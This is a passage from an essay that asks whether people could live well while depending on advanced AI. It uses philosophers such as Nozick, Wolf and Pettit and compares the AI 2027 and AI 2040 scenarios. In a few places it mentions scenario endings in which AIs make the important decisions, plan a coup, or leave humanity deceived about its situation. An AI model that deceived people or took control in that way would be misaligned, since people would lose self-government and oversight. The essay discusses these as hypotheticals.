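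Suits's definition also shows why a sham job is a poor substitute for a game. The office workers in *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* take on pointless obstacles each morning for the salary rather than for the sake of the activity, and they feel guilty about the rest of the day. If a government or an AI wants to give people artificial purpose, it should tell them so and let them refuse.

Alexander doubts that even sport would last. Suppose a computer could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much she could lift next year. Only people with the best genes would compete, and the winner would be whoever never missed a session. If people had artificial bodies, the richest might buy the best one, and sporting talent would mostly consist of exploiting the rules. This is a good argument about championships but a much weaker one about everyone else, since nearly all of the more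 than 50,000 people who run the London Marathon know they won't win.

Suits had a deeper doubt about his own utopia, suspecting that many people wouldn't accept a life made up of games. Near the end of the book, his grasshopper has a vision in which people discover that they have only been playing games and decide that their lives aren't worth living, because they need to believe they are doing something useful.

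John Danaher, a philosopher in Ireland, is more confident. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues that paid work is bad for most people because it puts them under a boss's power and takes over the rest of their lives. He thinks they should welcome machines that do their jobs for them. He worries more about automation outside work, where machines can capture people's attention, make decisions that nobody understands, and cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world.

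Danaher suggests that people could respond by merging with technology to keep up with the machines, or by giving up the competition for control of the outside world and devoting themselves to games, crafts and communities of their own making. He prefers the second option and calls it a virtual utopia, though it doesn't require virtual reality and could include something like a chess club. People there would still develop skills and virtues and make real friends.

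Danaher probably makes the best case for accepting a comfortable life without much influence, because he is frank about its drawbacks. He answers the objection about happiness well and the one about meaning reasonably well. But people who withdraw into games leave others, or the machines, to run everything else and decide how much land and electricity the players get.

### Is a pleasant life enough?

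The most famous argument against the view that pleasure is the only good comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone in it could believe they were writing a great novel while floating in a tank with electrodes on their brain. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to actually do things, be a certain kind of person, and have contact with reality.

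People's reluctance to plug into such a machine is partly reluctance to change. For a 2010 paper, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in one all along, and offered them a return to real life. When he told them nothing about that life, nearly half chose to stay. A child born in 2030 might find the "opium haze" as normal as people today find television, and her contentment wouldn't show whether it was good for her.

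Nozick's argument applies to people who spend their days in virtual worlds that simulate achievement, but not to a woman in 2029 who is bringing up a son and singing in a choir, since both are real. The race ending of AI 2027 is closer to Nozick's machine than the slowdown ending is. In 2029, its people have real families and homes, and they are delighted with a world that seems to be in excellent order. But they are completely mistaken about that world and don't know the most important fact about their situation.

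Susan Wolf gives a more precise account of what might be missing. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she argues that a life is meaningful when someone loves things that are worth loving and engages with them in a positive way. Feeling fulfilled isn't enough, and Wolf gives the examples of a woman whose life revolves around her pet goldfish and someone who copies out *War and Peace* by hand. A bored aid worker also falls short, because the work is worthwhile but the worker doesn't care about it.

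By this standard, many people in 2029 would be fine. A grandfather who teaches his granddaughter to fish loves something worth loving and does something good for her. A robot may teach fishing better, but she wanted to go with him. The superconsumers fall short, even if they are very happy. Wolf's view therefore supports the warning in AI 2027, but not the broader claim that life without necessary work must be meaningless.

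In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discusses Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a civilisation whose people live for centuries in luxury while vastly superior AIs called Minds make nearly all the important decisions. Yudkowsky objects that humanity as a whole is no longer the main character of its own story. He would rather build powerful AI that isn't a person, so that it doesn't push people aside, and let humans grow more capable over time.

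An obvious reply is that hardly anyone is a main character now. Alexander notes that most people are just getting by, not transforming society or pursuing a great mission. A bus driver in Leeds doesn't expect to change history, and he doesn't think that makes his life worthless.

A bus driver today belongs to a species that decides its own future, and his daughter might help cure a disease or start a political party. In the Culture, the society run by superintelligent Minds in Iain M. Banks's novels, she couldn't do anything important that a Mind wouldn't do better. The 2030 chapter of AI 2027 closely resembles the Culture in this respect, since the AIs plan even the coup that brings democracy to China. AI 2040 does better for most of the 2030s, because people keep the AIs in guarded data centres and still choose the policies.

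### Families, gentlemen and Florence Nightingale

Many people already find most of their meaning outside work. In 2021, the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 rich countries to describe in their own words what makes life meaningful. In the median country, 38 percent mentioned family and 25 percent mentioned their job. A woman who answered "my children and my church" would keep both in either scenario and have more time for them. But some of those who said "family" were probably also thinking of providing for it, which a machine would take over.

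Some people in the past also lived well without jobs. Alexander describes a stereotypical British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog, plays a game and ends the day with Jane Austen by the fire. Nobody accuses him of living in an experience machine. Some of these gentlemen did much more. Charles Darwin, who never needed a salary, spent eight years studying barnacles.

Bertrand Russell argued in *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) that the leisured class had produced nearly all of what people call civilisation. He also admitted that for every Darwin there were tens of thousands of country gentlemen who never thought about anything more intelligent than fox-hunting. Their example suggests that a life of leisure can be cheerful but fairly pointless, though Russell hoped for better results if everyone had leisure and a good education.

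But these men weren't dependent. They owned the land, sat in Parliament and tried poachers in court. Because they had this power, their lives are very poor evidence that people can do without it, though they are good evidence that people can do without a job.

Their wives and daughters are a much closer match for people in AI 2027. A rich Victorian woman had food, servants and plenty of time, but before 1870 an English wife's earnings legally belonged to her husband, and she couldn't vote for the Parliament that made the law. Florence Nightingale grew up in such a family. In *Cassandra*, an essay from the early 1850s, she raged that women had passion and intelligence but nothing serious to do with them, and that anyone could interrupt them because their time supposedly had no value.

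Nightingale could escape by becoming a nurse and reformer because soldiers were dying for lack of competent care. A young woman in 2036 who felt the same would have more trouble, because the hospitals would already be excellent. Comfort doesn't remove that part of Nightingale's complaint, which is about meaning.

Some Victorian women were happy at home, and some had kind husbands who gave them whatever they asked for, but many still campaigned for property rights and the vote. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason in *Republicanism* (1997), where he argues that a person isn't free if someone else could interfere in her life at will, even if he never does. On this view, even a wife with a kind husband isn't free, because she depends on him staying kind.

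The same is true of someone who lives on a generous basic income from the Oversight Committee. She might be happy, and her family and friends might give her life plenty of meaning, so neither of those complaints applies to her. But she still has to hope the committee stays generous. Pettit's argument also suggests that depending on others isn't bad in itself. Pensioners depend on taxpayers too, but they can vote. People need control over those they depend on, and they can have that without producing anything.

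### Security without the means to act

AI 2040 gives people more control than AI 2027 does, but it has drawn a similar criticism. A 2026 essay on New Work New Culture, a website about the philosopher Frithjof Bergmann's ideas, praised the scenario for treating safety, ownership and distribution as a single political problem, but argued that a citizen's dividend protects people from need without giving them the means to act. Someone with money may still have no workshop, no place to learn and no say in the systems she relies on. The essay calls this a "golden cage" and compares it to a very well-funded waiting room.

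Bergmann's followers want societies to provide "freedom substrates", such as workshops, places of learning, local production, and access to energy and computing power that doesn't depend on a single supplier. They propose five questions for any future without compulsory work, which can be put to both scenarios:

| Question | AI 2027 in 2029 | AI 2040 in the mid-2030s |
|---|---|---|
| Are people secure without new digital dependencies? | Secure, but dependent on AIs that the committee controls | Secure, with a choice of AI companies |
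| Do knowledge and productive tools stay accessible? | A small group controls the most powerful AIs | Research is public and dozens of companies compete |
| Are there places to learn judgement and responsibility? | Not described | Mostly left open |
| Can people contest decisions? | They vote, but can't remove the committee | Yes, though leaving the deal with China would be very costly |
| Do people make things and care for each other, or become an audience? | Some find their own way and many consume | Many new ideologies, but little detail |

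People could get tools more easily than the criticism implies. An adult with a dividend of $1 million a year could buy a robot permit at its 2032 price with about ten weeks' income, and a few neighbours could easily equip a workshop. An AI tutor could also teach them to repair a solar installation, one of the skills that, according to the essay, money can't provide.

Making the workshop matter is harder. If a robot would repair the panels faster and better, the neighbours are playing a game in Suits's sense. It may be an excellent game, but the essay's aim is for people to take responsibility for something together, and that requires decisions whose results they have to live with.

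Politics could supply some of these. Alexander notes that Bostrom hardly mentions politics, although many philosophers have considered it the highest human activity, and that people in utopia would still have plenty to argue about. His example is Bostrom's suggestion of zones without the usual safety technology, where a climber who falls can die. People would have to decide whether such zones should be legal, and whether a climber dying in a crevasse may change her mind and call for rescue. A town that decided these questions itself would have self-government, and arguing about them would give people something to do that isn't a game.

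### Which argument supports which complaint?

Defenders of comfortable dependence mostly respond to the objection that people would be unhappy. Critics are mainly concerned with meaning or self-government, so the two sides often fail to address each other's arguments.

| Argument | Unhappiness | Lack of meaning | Lack of self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's pleasure and rich experience | Answers it | Leaves it in dispute | Assumes it away |
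| Suits and Danaher on games | Answers it for many people | Answers it partly, since helping others can't become a game | Leaves it standing |
| Nozick's experience machine | No bearing | Supports it for people in simulated lives | No direct bearing |
| Wolf on worthwhile love | No bearing | Supports it for superconsumers only | No bearing |
| Yudkowsky on main characters | No bearing | Supports it for humanity as a whole | Supports it |
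| Family, faith and friendship | Answers it for many people | Answers it for many people | Leaves it standing |
| Leisured gentlemen | Answers it | Answers it for the Darwins | No help, because they held power |
| Nightingale and Pettit | Nightingale supports it | Nightingale supports it | Pettit supports it strongly |
| New Work | Little bearing | Supports it | Supports it |

### What would it cost to refuse?

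None of these complaints would justify giving up the benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If the medicine in either scenario could prevent a quarter of those deaths, about 15 million more people would die for each year it was delayed. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Few of them would turn down an income because it might leave them without enough challenges.

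Bostrom criticises the wish to keep the world as it is. The review *Deep Utopia* (2024), on the blog Bayesian Investor, quotes his thought experiment about an advanced civilisation that arrives on Earth and wants above all to preserve the ecosystem in its natural splendour, including its predators and human psychopaths. People would be appalled if the visitors could end so much suffering but left it in place because they admired the ecosystem. Someone who would withhold a cure to protect other people's sense of purpose is acting much like those visitors.

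People would rarely have to choose between cures and meaning, because anyone who wanted a harder life could have one without stopping a neighbour's cancer treatment. Alexander asks whether utopia would have its own Amish, who do heavy farm work and go hungry if the corn doesn't grow. Adults could reasonably choose that life, but letting their children go hungry too would be much harder to defend.

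Speed is a harder tradeoff. Plan A's decade of delay could lead to many deaths if superintelligence would have brought cures sooner. The delay could still save more lives than it loses, because reducing the risk of human extinction by even one percentage point saves about 80 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. It would also give people time to decide what sort of life they want. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the plan is also meant to keep the whole process reversible. This matters because a comfortable life is much better if people can still change it.

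The loss of self-government is the complaint most worth acting on. Contented people can still lose everything if whoever provides for them changes course, and people who find their lives empty have a better chance of fixing that if they can change the rules. In a benign ending where people trade power for cures and comfort, they give up something the cures didn't require, since a cure for cancer works just as well when voters control the government that pays for it.
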